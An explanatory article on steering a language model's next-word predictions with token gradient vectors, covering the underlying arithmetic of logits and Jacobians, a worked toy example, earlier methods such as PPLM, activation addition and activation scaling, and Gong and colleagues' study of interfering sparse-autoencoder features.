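# Steering a language model's next-word predictions with token gradient vectors

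## How internal vectors become next-word probabilities, and what a gradient tells us

A token gradient vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations, computed by differentiating through the model at or toward a chosen word. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs can make related words more likely to come next, and subtracting it can make them less likely. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's output by editing its internal state during a run, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. The technique is also useful in interpretability research, because the words whose probabilities change are evidence about what the direction represents.

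The term "token gradient vector" can refer to two different gradients. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) differentiates a layer's activations with respect to a word in the input, which gives an input-side gradient. The Jacobian lens, the method in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), differentiates the output with respect to a layer's activations, which gives an output-side gradient. Only the output-side gradient has a direct arithmetical link to next-word probabilities.

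### From a prompt to a probability

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, the words or pieces of words that it reads and predicts. The prompt "The capital of France is" has five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers called the token's embedding. In GPT-2-Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use a lot because it takes little compute to study, each embedding has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

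From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "France". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's update like this, leaving normalization out:

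h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part adds its result to the current state, so the state at any layer equals the starting embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. This makes steering easy, because a researcher who adds a vector at layer 6 changes the state the same way the layers do, and the later layers process the sum like any other state.

After the last layer, the vector at the final position ("is") goes through one more normalization, which brings it to a standard size. LayerNorm, the older kind, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, σ, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the mean. The model then takes the inner product of the result with each token's unembedding vector: it multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products. That number is the token's logit, its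 raw score. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that the gain and the mean subtraction are linear, so one can fold them into the unembedding vector beforehand. Write u_t for the folded vector of token t and h_L for the final state. Then, up to a constant,

z_t = u_t · h_L / σ

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

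p_t = exp(z_t) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model as a distribution in which a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of a context vector and a token vector. This inner product is the token's logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. The log-probability of token t is log p_t = z_t − log Z, where z_t is its logit and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. This matters for steering because a token's probability can fall even as its logit rises, if other logits rise enough.

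### Features, and how many of them fit

The individual numbers inside a model mostly don't have separate meanings. Barez and colleagues review many findings that single neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. There is even less reason to look at coordinates in the residual stream one by one, because no operation there singles them out and a meaningful direction may lie at any angle to them.

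Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to stand for one concept or pattern. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ, the inner product φ · h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to the state changes the model's behavior to match. In a strong version, the whole state is a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats a claim of linearity as well defined only relative to a specific model, a place in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. By that standard, a steering vector such as "the Paris direction" is also specific to those four choices,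 though people often discuss it as if it were one thing.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for 768 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use this to hold more features than they have dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider m features, at most k of them active in any one text, and require a simple inner product to recover each one to within a small error. They prove that a number of dimensions on the order of k² log m is enough, and that it cannot be much smaller. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is interference, an overlap between feature directions that Gong and colleagues measure by cosine similarity. When a text contains one feature, the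 reading for another comes out a little too high or too low. These errors stay small in total as long as few features are active at once.

That proof is about capacity and doesn't show what trained models do. Barez and colleagues note that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

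Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction along which a model writes a feature from the direction along which it reads one. In their example, the written directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the reading direction for "cat" is at right angles to the written direction for "happy", so writing "happy" doesn't change the reading for "cat". An output-side gradient is a reading direction because it measures how much a given change to the state counts toward a word. Using it as a steering vector means writing along a reading direction, which can work very well even if the model itself writes that word along a different direction.

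To find features without naming them in advance, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each nonzero number measures how strongly one feature is present. Each feature has its own fixed direction, and the weighted sum of those directions approximately rebuilds the original vector. Gong and colleagues used ready-made SAEs for GPT-2-Small and for Pythia-70M, an even smaller open model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, more than forty for every coordinate of GPT-2-Small's residual stream. Because a feature direction is also a vector that can be added to the state, it is the natural alternative to a gradient.

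### The gradient of a word at a layer

A derivative is the rate at which one number changes as another changes. A logit depends on all 768 coordinates of an earlier state, so it has 768 derivatives, which together form its gradient. When many numbers depend on many others, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j.

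*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) spells out which function to differentiate. Fix a text. Take the state at some layer and position, replace it with an arbitrary vector x, and let the layers above compute as usual. The final state is now a function F(x). The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of F, taken at the state h that the model actually had. For a small push δ,

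F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

This first-order approximation replaces the true response of all the upper layers with the straight-line response that matches it at h. J differs for each text and for each later position that the push can reach through attention, which is why the Jacobian lens averages over many texts.

Now put the logit back in. Hold σ fixed, and choose units in which it equals 1. Then

Δz_t ≈ u_t · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu_t) · δ

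The second step moves the matrix from one side of the inner product to the other, which means swapping its rows and columns (the superscript T stands for "transpose"). The vector

v_t = Jᵀu_t

is the output-side gradient of token t at that layer. It is the token's unembedding vector, pulled back through the layers in between, and it lies in the same space as h. Nobody has to build J to get it for one text. In GPT-2-Small J has 589,824 entries, but backpropagation, the same algorithm that trains networks, produces Jᵀu_t in a single backward pass. If the layers in between did nothing at all, J would be the identity matrix and v_t would simply equal u_t.

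An inner product equals the two lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. So of all pushes of a given length, the one along v_t raises the logit of t the most, at least to first order. That is the whole case for steering with it. What happens to the other words follows from the same formula. Push along the gradient of some token s, with strength α, so that δ = αv_s:

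Δz_t ≈ α (v_t · v_s)

The change for s itself is α times the squared length of v_s, which is positive whenever α is. The change for any other word is positive if its gradient points partly in the same direction as v_s, negative if it points partly in the opposite direction, and zero if the two are at right angles. These changes to other words are the side effects of steering. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it reverses the sign of every change.

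There is no such formula for an input-side gradient. It describes how the layers *below* respond to a change in a word that the model has already read, and its definition doesn't involve the logits. Whether adding it makes that word, or any word, more likely must be tested by experiment.

### Three words and a matrix

A model with two coordinates and three words is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the state at the steered layer is h = (1, 0), the model has no normalization, and the layers above are linear, with a Jacobian J whose rows are (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The final state is Jh = (1, 0), so the logits are 1 for Paris, 1 for Berlin and −1 for apple.

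We get the gradients by multiplying each unembedding vector by Jᵀ, whose rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). For Paris, the gradient is (1, 0.5 + 1) = (1, 1.5). We then add half of it, (0.5, 0.75), to the state.

| Word | Unembedding u | Gradient v | Logit before | Probability before | Change in logit | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 47% | +1.625 | 2.625 | 59% |
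| Berlin | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1 | 47% | +1.25 | 2.25 | 40% |
| apple | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 6% | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1% |

The changes follow from the formula. For Berlin, the change is 0.5 × (1×1 + 1×1.5) = 1.25. Running the steered state through the model gives the same change. The final state becomes (1.875, 0.75), and its inner product with Berlin's unembedding vector is 2.25, which is 1.25 higher than before steering.

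Berlin's logit has gone up by 1.25, but its probability has dropped by about seven percentage points. The gradients of Paris and Berlin point in similar directions, so a push toward Paris raises both logits, but it raises Paris's more, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For a small push, a word gains probability exactly when its logit rises faster than the average logit, where the average weights each word by its current probability. Per unit of α, the logits here move by 3.25 for Paris, 2.5 for Berlin and −1 for apple. The weighted average is about 2.63, slightly more than Berlin's 2.5, so Berlin's probability falls.

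Whether a word rises can therefore depend on whether we measure logits or probabilities. Steering toward Paris raises Berlin's logit but lowers its probability. For every word, the change in logit exceeds the change in log-probability by the same amount, which is the change in log Z (about 1.40 here). Murphy and Brostow remove this shared offset before they test predicted side effects against measured ones.

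### When the push is large

In the toy model, the formula for the logits is exact at any steering strength because everything above the steered layer is linear. Real layers are not linear, because MLPs use nonlinear activation functions, attention computes its weights with a softmax, and normalization divides by the size of the vector. The Jacobian at h + δ therefore differs from the Jacobian at h, and a gradient computed at h gradually becomes a less accurate estimate of the gradient at h + δ as δ grows.

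Some of the best measurements of this error come from attribution patching, a method that uses a gradient to estimate how an output score would change if one component of the model had a different activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with the true changes. By Taylor's theorem, the leading error term is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Doubling δ therefore doubles the predicted effect but quadruples this term. Across fourteen pairings of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters, the average error on the five most important components ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On the factual-recall tasks, it was at least 42%. These figures are for replacing one activation with another, often after swapping in a random word. Steering with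 a gradient relies on the same straight-line assumption, though the error could be smaller for a steering vector of modest length.

Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature at the changed neuron itself was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the full network (correlation 0.04), so most of the error comes from how the downstream layers respond. Adding the second-order term usually reduced the error. On one task with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, however, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was too big for that correction too. Splitting the change into five steps and recomputing the derivatives at each brought the error down to 18%.

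*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching was about as inaccurate on versions of GPT-2-Small with LayerNorm removed as on the original. Although people usually suspect normalization, much of the inaccuracy presumably comes from attention and the MLPs.

It is less clear how far the straight-line range extends. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small disturbances through the layers of a language model and found that their later size was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, where perfect linearity would give 1. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the state after the first layer from one prompt's activation to another's. The output barely changed for a stretch, then changed sharply at a boundary. The two results are probably compatible, since the first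 concerns the size of internal disturbances and the second concerns predictions over a much longer distance. But a gradient taken in the middle of a flat region is close to zero and carries little information about the sharp change at the region's boundary.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as α grows without limit, a transformer's logits approach the fixed values you get by normalizing the steering vector alone and applying the unembedding. Later layers normalize their inputs, so their contributions stay bounded, while the added vector grows with α and outweighs everything else in the residual stream. In this limit, neither the prompt nor the Jacobian affects the predictions. A small push along v_s favors words according to v_t · v_s, while a very large one favors them according to the overlap of v_s with their unembedding vectors,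 so the same vector can promote different words at different strengths. The toy model also levels off if we add a final RMSNorm. Paris then starts at 49%, and no push along its gradient raises it above 59%.

As the steering strength α increases, the probability of most words rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a simplified model whose logits change linearly with α, and their experiments, which covered eleven language models, show the same hump in real models. Their steering vectors are differences between average activations rather than gradients, but the hump comes from softmax, so the same explanation applies to gradients. A word's probability rises only while its logit's slope is above the probability-weighted average slope. As α increases, the words with the fastest-rising logits take up more of the probability and raise that average, so a word with a middling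 slope eventually falls below it. In the toy model (without the RMSNorm), Berlin has a middling slope, and its probability peaks at α ≈ −0.11. The unsteered prompt, at α = 0, is already just past that peak, so even the smallest push toward Paris lowers Berlin's probability.

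## 2019–2024: Earlier uses of gradients to push a model toward chosen words

The closest predecessor of the token gradient vector is the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), a method for steering a trained model toward a topic without further training. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, tested it on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In its simplest form, a topic is a list of words, such as the science list, which includes "astronomy", "atom", "weather" and "weigh". Before the model generates each token, PPLM computes a gradient toward the listed words and shifts the model's stored activations along it.

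### A word list as the target

PPLM's score for a topic is the log of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

S = log Σ p_w, summed over the words w on the list

Any listed word can raise S, whatever happens to the others. If we write each probability as exp(z_w) / Z and differentiate, we get

∇S = Σ q_w v_w − Σ p_k v_k

Here v_k is the gradient of token k's logit, and q_w is word w's share of the list's total probability. The sum with q runs over the list, and the sum with p runs over the whole vocabulary. So PPLM steers with a weighted mix of output-side gradients, and the weights depend on the text so far. If "atom" has a probability of 3%, "fossil" has 1% and the other listed words have almost none, q is about 0.75 for "atom" and 0.25 for "fossil".

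Subtracting the average makes ∇S a gradient of log-probability rather than of a logit. In the toy model with Paris, Berlin and apple, the logit gradient for Paris was (1, 1.5). With only Paris in the list, ∇S is about (0.13, 0.33). This vector points more toward the second coordinate, where the unembedding vectors of Paris and Berlin differ, so a smaller share of the push raises both words together.

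PPLM applies its push to the keys and values that attention uses. In each layer, every earlier position has a key, which determines how strongly later positions draw on it, and a value, which is what they receive from it. Text-generation software keeps these vectors in memory, and earlier text can affect new tokens only through them. The change to them, ΔH, starts at zero and grows in steps:

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇S / ‖∇S‖^γ

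α sets the step size, and γ sets how the gradient's length affects the step. With γ = 1, every step has length α. The topic experiments used α = 0.01, γ = 1.5 and three steps per token, recomputing the gradient at each step. Taking small steps this way reduces the straight-line error, much as splitting a change into five steps did for Zhang and Wang. Dathathri and colleagues got more fluent text when they changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens.

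They also changed the normalization for word lists. A passage about science needs a science word somewhere but not at every position, so they divided the gradient by the largest gradient norm so far in the passage instead of the current one. This made the steps smaller where a listed word was unlikely to appear.

Left unchecked, this procedure soon produces nonsense, and PPLM has two corrections for that. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the steered next-token distribution has moved from the original. Its gradient joins each update with a weight of 0.01. The other correction leaves ΔH alone and mixes the two distributions just before sampling:

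p_final ∝ p_steered^0.9 × p_original^0.1

Suppose steering has raised a word from 0.01% to 10%. The mix gives it about 5% before rescaling, so a word that the original model found very implausible loses about half of its gain. (For the religion topic, the exponents were 0.8 and 0.2.)

Nine annotators compared passages on seven topics and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Each variant produced 420 passages. "Best of 10" means the software generated ten passages at a time and kept those with the highest topic scores.

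| Variant | On topic | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 |
| Plain GPT-2, best of 10 | 15.8% | 3.68 |
| Gradient updates | 46.9% | 3.39 |
| Gradient updates, best of 10 | 51.7% | 3.52 |

The gradient updates accounted for nearly all of the gain but slightly reduced fluency. Results varied a lot by topic. With both updates and selection, 69.4% of the politics passages were on topic, but only 27.2% of the military ones were.

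In a comparison with PPLM, weighted decoding multiplied the probability of each listed word by eleven without changing the model's internal state. Annotators judged 35.7% of its passages to be on topic, against 47.8% for PPLM. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the gap to PPLM's use of related words that are not on the list. In one science passage, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". These related words are side effects in the sense of the previous section, but here they helped keep the text on topic.

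The method fails when the steps are too large. At α = 0.05, a passage that began with "The potato" and was steered toward science ended up repeating the word "experiment". The weights q_w probably contribute, because a listed word that becomes more probable than the others also gets a larger share of the next gradient. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens greatly reduced the repetition.

Dathathri and colleagues also steered a model away from toxic text by stepping against the gradient of a small classifier trained to detect toxic comments. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the toxic share of outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On plain prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, it fell from 8–12% to 4–10%, a much smaller drop.

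PPLM computes an update, ΔH, from the current text, uses it for one token, and then computes a new one for the next token. Generation therefore needs several backward passes per token, and PPLM produces no fixed vector that someone could inspect or try on another prompt.

### Vectors computed in advance

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did obtain fixed vectors, one for each target sentence. They worked with GPT-2-Small and kept its weights frozen. Starting from a random vector z, they added it to the hidden state, computed the log-probability of the whole target sentence, and used the gradient with respect to z to improve z. They repeated this until they had a vector that approximately maximizes

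Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, z), summed over the tokens of the sentence

The model then had to write out the sentence from only z and a start token. Subramani and colleagues scored the match with BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences and reaches 100 for a perfect copy. BLEU was above 99 with the vector in layer 6 or 7 of 12, even when they added it only at the first position. It dropped to 34 when they added the vector to the embeddings, and to 7 when they added it just before the unembedding. They attributed the failure just before the unembedding to how little capacity the model has left there. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because with no layers above it, z adds the same bonus u_t · z to word t at every step, which cannot put words in order.

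It's hard to say what such a vector represents. Subramani and colleagues found that random strings of tokens were harder to recover than real sentences, with shuffled sentences in between, so the vectors do rely on what the model has learned about language. But a vector of 768 numbers takes 1,536 bytes at ordinary precision, more than the roughly 900 bytes of a 128-word text, so it could store much of the sentence outright. The procedure optimizes the vector only to reproduce that sentence and doesn't favor directions the model uses for concepts.

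The group also subtracted the mean vector for 100 positive restaurant reviews from the mean for 100 negative ones, then added multiples of the difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!". Adding the difference once didn't change the output. At 1.5 times the difference, the model repeated "bitter taste", and at twice the difference it wrote "the taste is unpleasant." The wide range over which the output stayed the same resembles the stable regions in the previous section.

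If a difference between averages is enough to steer, the optimization may be unnecessary. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dropped it. Their method, activation addition, needs two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and no gradient:

1. Pad the prompts to the same number of tokens and run the model on each.
2. Record the residual stream at one layer and subtract one recording from the other.
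3. Multiply the difference by a strength c.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt and add the result at the same layer, starting at the front of the prompt.

Activation addition is still related to derivatives. It swaps a whole word and measures the resulting change in the layer's activation, which an input-side gradient would only estimate. With either method, only an experiment can show which words become more likely.

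Turner and colleagues did that experiment on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their vector was the activation for "weddings" minus the activation for a blank space, so it was built from two inputs without specifying any output words. They ran the model with and without it on about 500,000 tokens of web text and averaged the change in log-probability for each token that occurred often enough. Most changes were roughly normally distributed, but a heavy tail of mainly wedding-related tokens rose by much more. The tokens that fell the most moved less than these and had no obvious theme.

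Turner and colleagues also tested the wedding vector at different layers. It already worked at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. To check for harm elsewhere, they ran the model on 29,774 factual sentences and found that the vector hardly changed how often the right answer ranked among its top predictions. This test would detect broad damage, but not whether a specific unrelated word became more likely in ordinary text.

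Steering reduced fluency by varying amounts. Steering movie reviews toward the opposite sentiment made a standard measure of disfluency 1.5 to 3 times worse. When the group steered the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 away from toxicity, disfluency rose only slightly, from 6.3 to 6.7, but the toxicity score also fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108. The user has to find a layer, a strength and a good pair of prompts by trial and error. Of the single-word topics the group tried, only "art" didn't get a clear boost.

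### Using the whole Jacobian as a map

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) differentiated the entire final state, whereas PPLM and the optimized vectors differentiate a single score. In the sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the state at "Davis" already contains much of the model's information about him by the middle layers. Let s be that state, and let o be the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation between them is a function F, so o = F(s), and its Jacobian is W = ∂o/∂s.

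If F is nearly linear for a relation such as "plays the instrument", then one matrix should work for every musician. To get it, Hernandez and colleagues averaged W over eight examples, did the same for an offset b, and predicted

o ≈ βWs + b

They needed the factor β, which was 2.25 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, because the plain Jacobian underestimated how far the output moves. They blame layer normalization, which hides changes in the size of a vector. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, show what would otherwise go wrong by rearranging the formula. With s_i for the example subjects and J_i for their Jacobians,

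βWs + b = mean of F(s_i) + β × mean of J_i(s − s_i)

The mean of F(s_i) is the same for every subject. Without amplification it dominates, and the map gives nearly the same answer for everyone.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations. For 48% of them, the map matched the full model's top prediction for most subjects. It failed badly on others, such as company CEOs, where no linear method they tried got above 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. This was early evidence that a method that averages Jacobians can miss facts the model reliably gets right.

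The same matrix can also change an answer. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final state o′ that the model produces for a guitarist and computed

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, they used an approximate inverse that ignores the directions in which W barely responds. Following a gradient uses the transpose Jᵀ instead. Suppose we want to move the toy model's final state from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). The inverse gives a push of (−0.25, 0.5), which reaches the target exactly. Applying Jᵀ to the same difference gives a push of (0, 0.5), which moves the final state to (1.25, 0.5). The gradient is the most efficient push for one word's logit, while the inverse is calculated to reach a complete final state, which also determines the logits of all the other words.

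These edits worked about as well as replacing the state of "Miles Davis" with the guitarist's own state. For almost all relations, they also succeeded more often than the map predicted answers correctly. A rough derivative can therefore be enough to steer the model to a different answer, so a successful edit doesn't show that the linear map describes how the model normally produces the answer.

Hernandez and colleagues also use the map to read a hidden state without editing it, and they call this tool the attribute lens. They tested it on 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood, for example by saying twice that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer for only 2% of the prompts, while the attribute lens, applied at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first for 54%.

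Rohweder and colleagues describe the 2026 Jacobian lens as "broadly similar" to these relation maps. The lens drops the offset b and averages over many kinds of prompts and many output positions instead of one relation's prompts and a single answer position. Rohweder and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the variation in the maps' success across relations comes from the subject rather than the relation. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the relation map matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. The researchers also averaged Jacobians over one neutral prompt per type of subject, "{} is known for", and measured how highly the resulting lens ranked the model's answers. Over 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the relation maps, although the lens's prompts didn't mention those relations. Facts that readily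 come up when the model describes a subject are apparently easier to read out with a Jacobian, regardless of the relation.

### Rescaling what is already there

Every method so far adds something to the model's activations. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, asked whether it's enough to turn existing activations up or down. Their opening example is the prompt "Rome is in" and a model that wrongly prefers "France" to "Italy". Their method multiplies each activation vector h by its own factor:

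h_new = h × (1 + βα)

Gradient-based training finds one number α for each chosen layer, position and component, and β is a dial for the whole set. With α = 0.5, the setting β = 1 lengthens the vector by half and β = −1 shortens it by half. An α below −1 reverses the vector when β = 1. The multipliers have to satisfy three criteria together:

- Effectiveness means that the dial flips the answer both ways. At β = 1 the correct token's logit must exceed the wrong one's, and at β = −1 the wrong one's must be higher. The score is the average shortfall in logits, so 0 is perfect and failures are negative.
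- Faithfulness means that other tokens keep their probabilities. Stoehr and colleagues measure it by the KL divergence between the steered and original distributions, as PPLM did. This includes the two answer tokens, so even a perfectly clean flip costs something.
- Minimality means that few places in the model change. Training penalizes the sum of the absolute values of all the multipliers, and the final score counts those larger than 0.01 in size.

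The tests used two kinds of short artificial prompts. In one, the model reads a false statement about a capital ("The capital of Germany is Paris") and then has to give the true one. In the other, it has to name who received something, as in "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". For comparison, the group trained ordinary additive steering vectors on the same objective, in the same places.

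On GPT-2-Small, they varied the weights of the criteria and, comparing two criteria at a time, kept the solutions that no other solution beat on both. For effectiveness and faithfulness, about half of these solutions used multipliers and half used vectors. For effectiveness and minimality, about 85% used multipliers. Multipliers have an obvious advantage on minimality because there are far fewer numbers to set. For a 19-token prompt and one component per layer in GPT-2-XL, there are 912 multipliers, while the steering vectors contain 1,459,200 numbers.

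Scaling isn't always as strong, though. In one comparison with identical settings, multipliers had an effectiveness of −1.57 on new capital-city prompts, while vectors had −0.12. With a different wording of the same length, both did much worse, at −2.66 and −2.16. Each multiplier also belongs to a fixed position, so to handle prompts of other lengths, Stoehr and colleagues computed α from the activation itself, as an inner product with a learned vector. This version works on prompts of any length and scored −0.30 on the new prompts.

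When Stoehr and colleagues trained the additive vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, although the places where they were largest were more consistent. This makes the vectors harder to interpret, because one that works is not necessarily the only direction that favors its word. Subramani and colleagues, by contrast, had found that eight random starts led to tightly clustered vectors for each sentence. The difference may come from how much each task constrains the vectors. In the earlier task a single vector had to reproduce a whole sentence, whereas hundreds of vectors together can flip a choice between two words in many ways.

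All of this work used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. It also tested a choice between two named answers, which is easier than making a word more likely relative to the whole vocabulary.

### What each method differentiates and what it can reuse

| Method | What it differentiates | Where the change goes | Recomputed for each prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists (Dathathri and colleagues) | Log of the listed words' total probability, with respect to stored keys and values | Keys and values of the last five tokens | Yes, and again for every new token |
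| Optimized vectors (Subramani and colleagues) | Log-probability of a whole sentence, with respect to the added vector | Hidden state, best in the middle layers | No, but each target sentence needs its own optimization |
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | Nothing | Residual stream at one layer, from the front of the prompt | No |
| Relation maps (Hernandez and colleagues) | Final state, with respect to the subject's state | Subject's last token at one layer | The map is reusable, but each edit depends on the old and new answers |
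| Activation scaling (Stoehr and colleagues) | Gap between two answers, plus penalties, with respect to the multipliers | Many layers and positions | No, but fixed multipliers need prompts of the same length |

None of these methods turns the gradient for one word into a fixed vector that works across prompts. PPLM with a one-word list computes a gradient close to the one needed, but only for the current text. Hernandez and colleagues average their derivatives over several texts, but those texts all express the same relation.

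## 2025: How a token gradient vector is built from a feature's strongest words

In *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* (May 2025), Gong, Lai and Song turned the gradient at a single word into a vector that they could add to other prompts. They were testing whether pushing a model along one feature makes the words of a second feature more likely, when the two features overlap inside the model but have unrelated meanings. They pushed the model in three ways: with SAE feature directions, with token gradients, and with extra text in the prompt. They revised the paper as *Signal in the Noise*, with James Evans as a fourth author, and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

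### Finding features that overlap but differ in meaning

The SAEs came from Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data. Gong and colleagues chose Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small because Neuronpedia had SAEs for the main parts of every layer in both models, including attention, the MLP and the residual stream. For each active feature, the site stores about 50 short texts that strongly activate it.

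Let ŵ_i be the SAE's direction for feature i, scaled to length 1. The interference between features i and j is the cosine similarity of their directions, which for vectors of length 1 is just the inner product:

I(i, j) = ŵ_i · ŵ_j

If two features have an interference of 0.4, pushing the state 10 units along the first moves it 4 units along the second and about 9.2 units at right angles to the second. The push therefore adds some of the second feature, but most of the movement is in other directions.

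An interference of 0.4 is very high for a space this large. In GPT-2-Small's 768 dimensions, the cosines between random directions average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.036. An SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs of features, and if their directions were random, probably none of those pairs would have a cosine as high as 0.3.

Most pairs of features with high interference have similar meanings, which makes them useless for this experiment. So in the 2025 version, Gong and colleagues grouped features by interference, with a threshold of 0.5, and searched the groups for pairs that differed both in meaning and in the words that activate them most. For comparison, they added features whose interference with the same target was lower, in four bands from 0–0.1 to 0.3–0.4.

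To measure similarity of meaning, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it. They converted the descriptions to vectors with a text-embedding model and took the cosine between the vectors. This cosine measures how similar the descriptions are in meaning, unlike interference, which concerns directions inside the model being studied. They also had DeepSeek-V3 describe the features of one attention layer in Pythia-70M. They gave it five texts per feature, with the activating words marked, and limited each description to 32 words. The resulting similarities closely matched those from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions.

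The next step was agglomerative clustering, which puts each feature in its own cluster and keeps merging the most similar clusters until no two are more similar than a cutoff. A target feature and the feature used to steer toward it had to come from different clusters. The 2025 version used a cutoff of 0.5. In the fifth MLP layer of Pythia-70M, this put legal proceedings and software licenses in separate clusters, and did the same with medical conditions and biochemistry, though few people would call either pair unrelated. The ICLR version uses stricter cutoffs, from 0.40 down to 0.15. Lowering the cutoff merges more features, so those that remain apart have less in common.

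Gong and colleagues don't name the linkage rule, which determines how the algorithm scores the similarity of two clusters. Single linkage compares their two closest members, so features in different clusters are always less similar than the cutoff, but average linkage doesn't guarantee this. Anyone repeating the experiment can avoid the problem by also checking each pair directly. The group did this for one comparison, selecting pairs with a similarity of meaning below 0.4 and an interference above 0.4.

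One of the resulting pairs joins a feature for the name "Beethoven" to a feature for expressions of frustration or annoyance. Other pairs are easier to explain, such as a feature for playing cards that interferes with one for people who write economic studies. Gong and colleagues used two models to look for hidden connections, and one of them, GPT-5-mini, identified that "Card" is also an author's surname. Both features respond to the same token, so some overlap is unsurprising. Among the interfering pairs that the group found in both small models, GPT-5-mini classified 26.8% as related and DeepSeek-V3 classified 9.5% as related. Both classified more than 70% of the pairs as unrelated.

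### From a text to a vector

Steering with a feature's direction ŵ_i requires an SAE for the model, which is expensive to train. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that would also work without one. They had noticed that a single token usually does most of the work of activating a feature, while the rest of the text dilutes it, so they built the vector from that token:

1. Take a text that strongly activates the feature. The group used the first three texts stored for each feature.
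2. Find the token in the text at which the feature is most active.
3. Run the model on the text up to the feature's layer, and record the activation a at that token's position.
4. Differentiate to get a gradient g.
5. Divide g by its length, so that only its direction remains.
6. Multiply this direction by a strength α and add it to the model's activations while the model reads a test sentence.

Appendix I.1 of the ICLR version gives the formula for steps 4 and 5:

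g = ∂⟨a, v⟩ / ∂e

ĝ = g / ‖g‖

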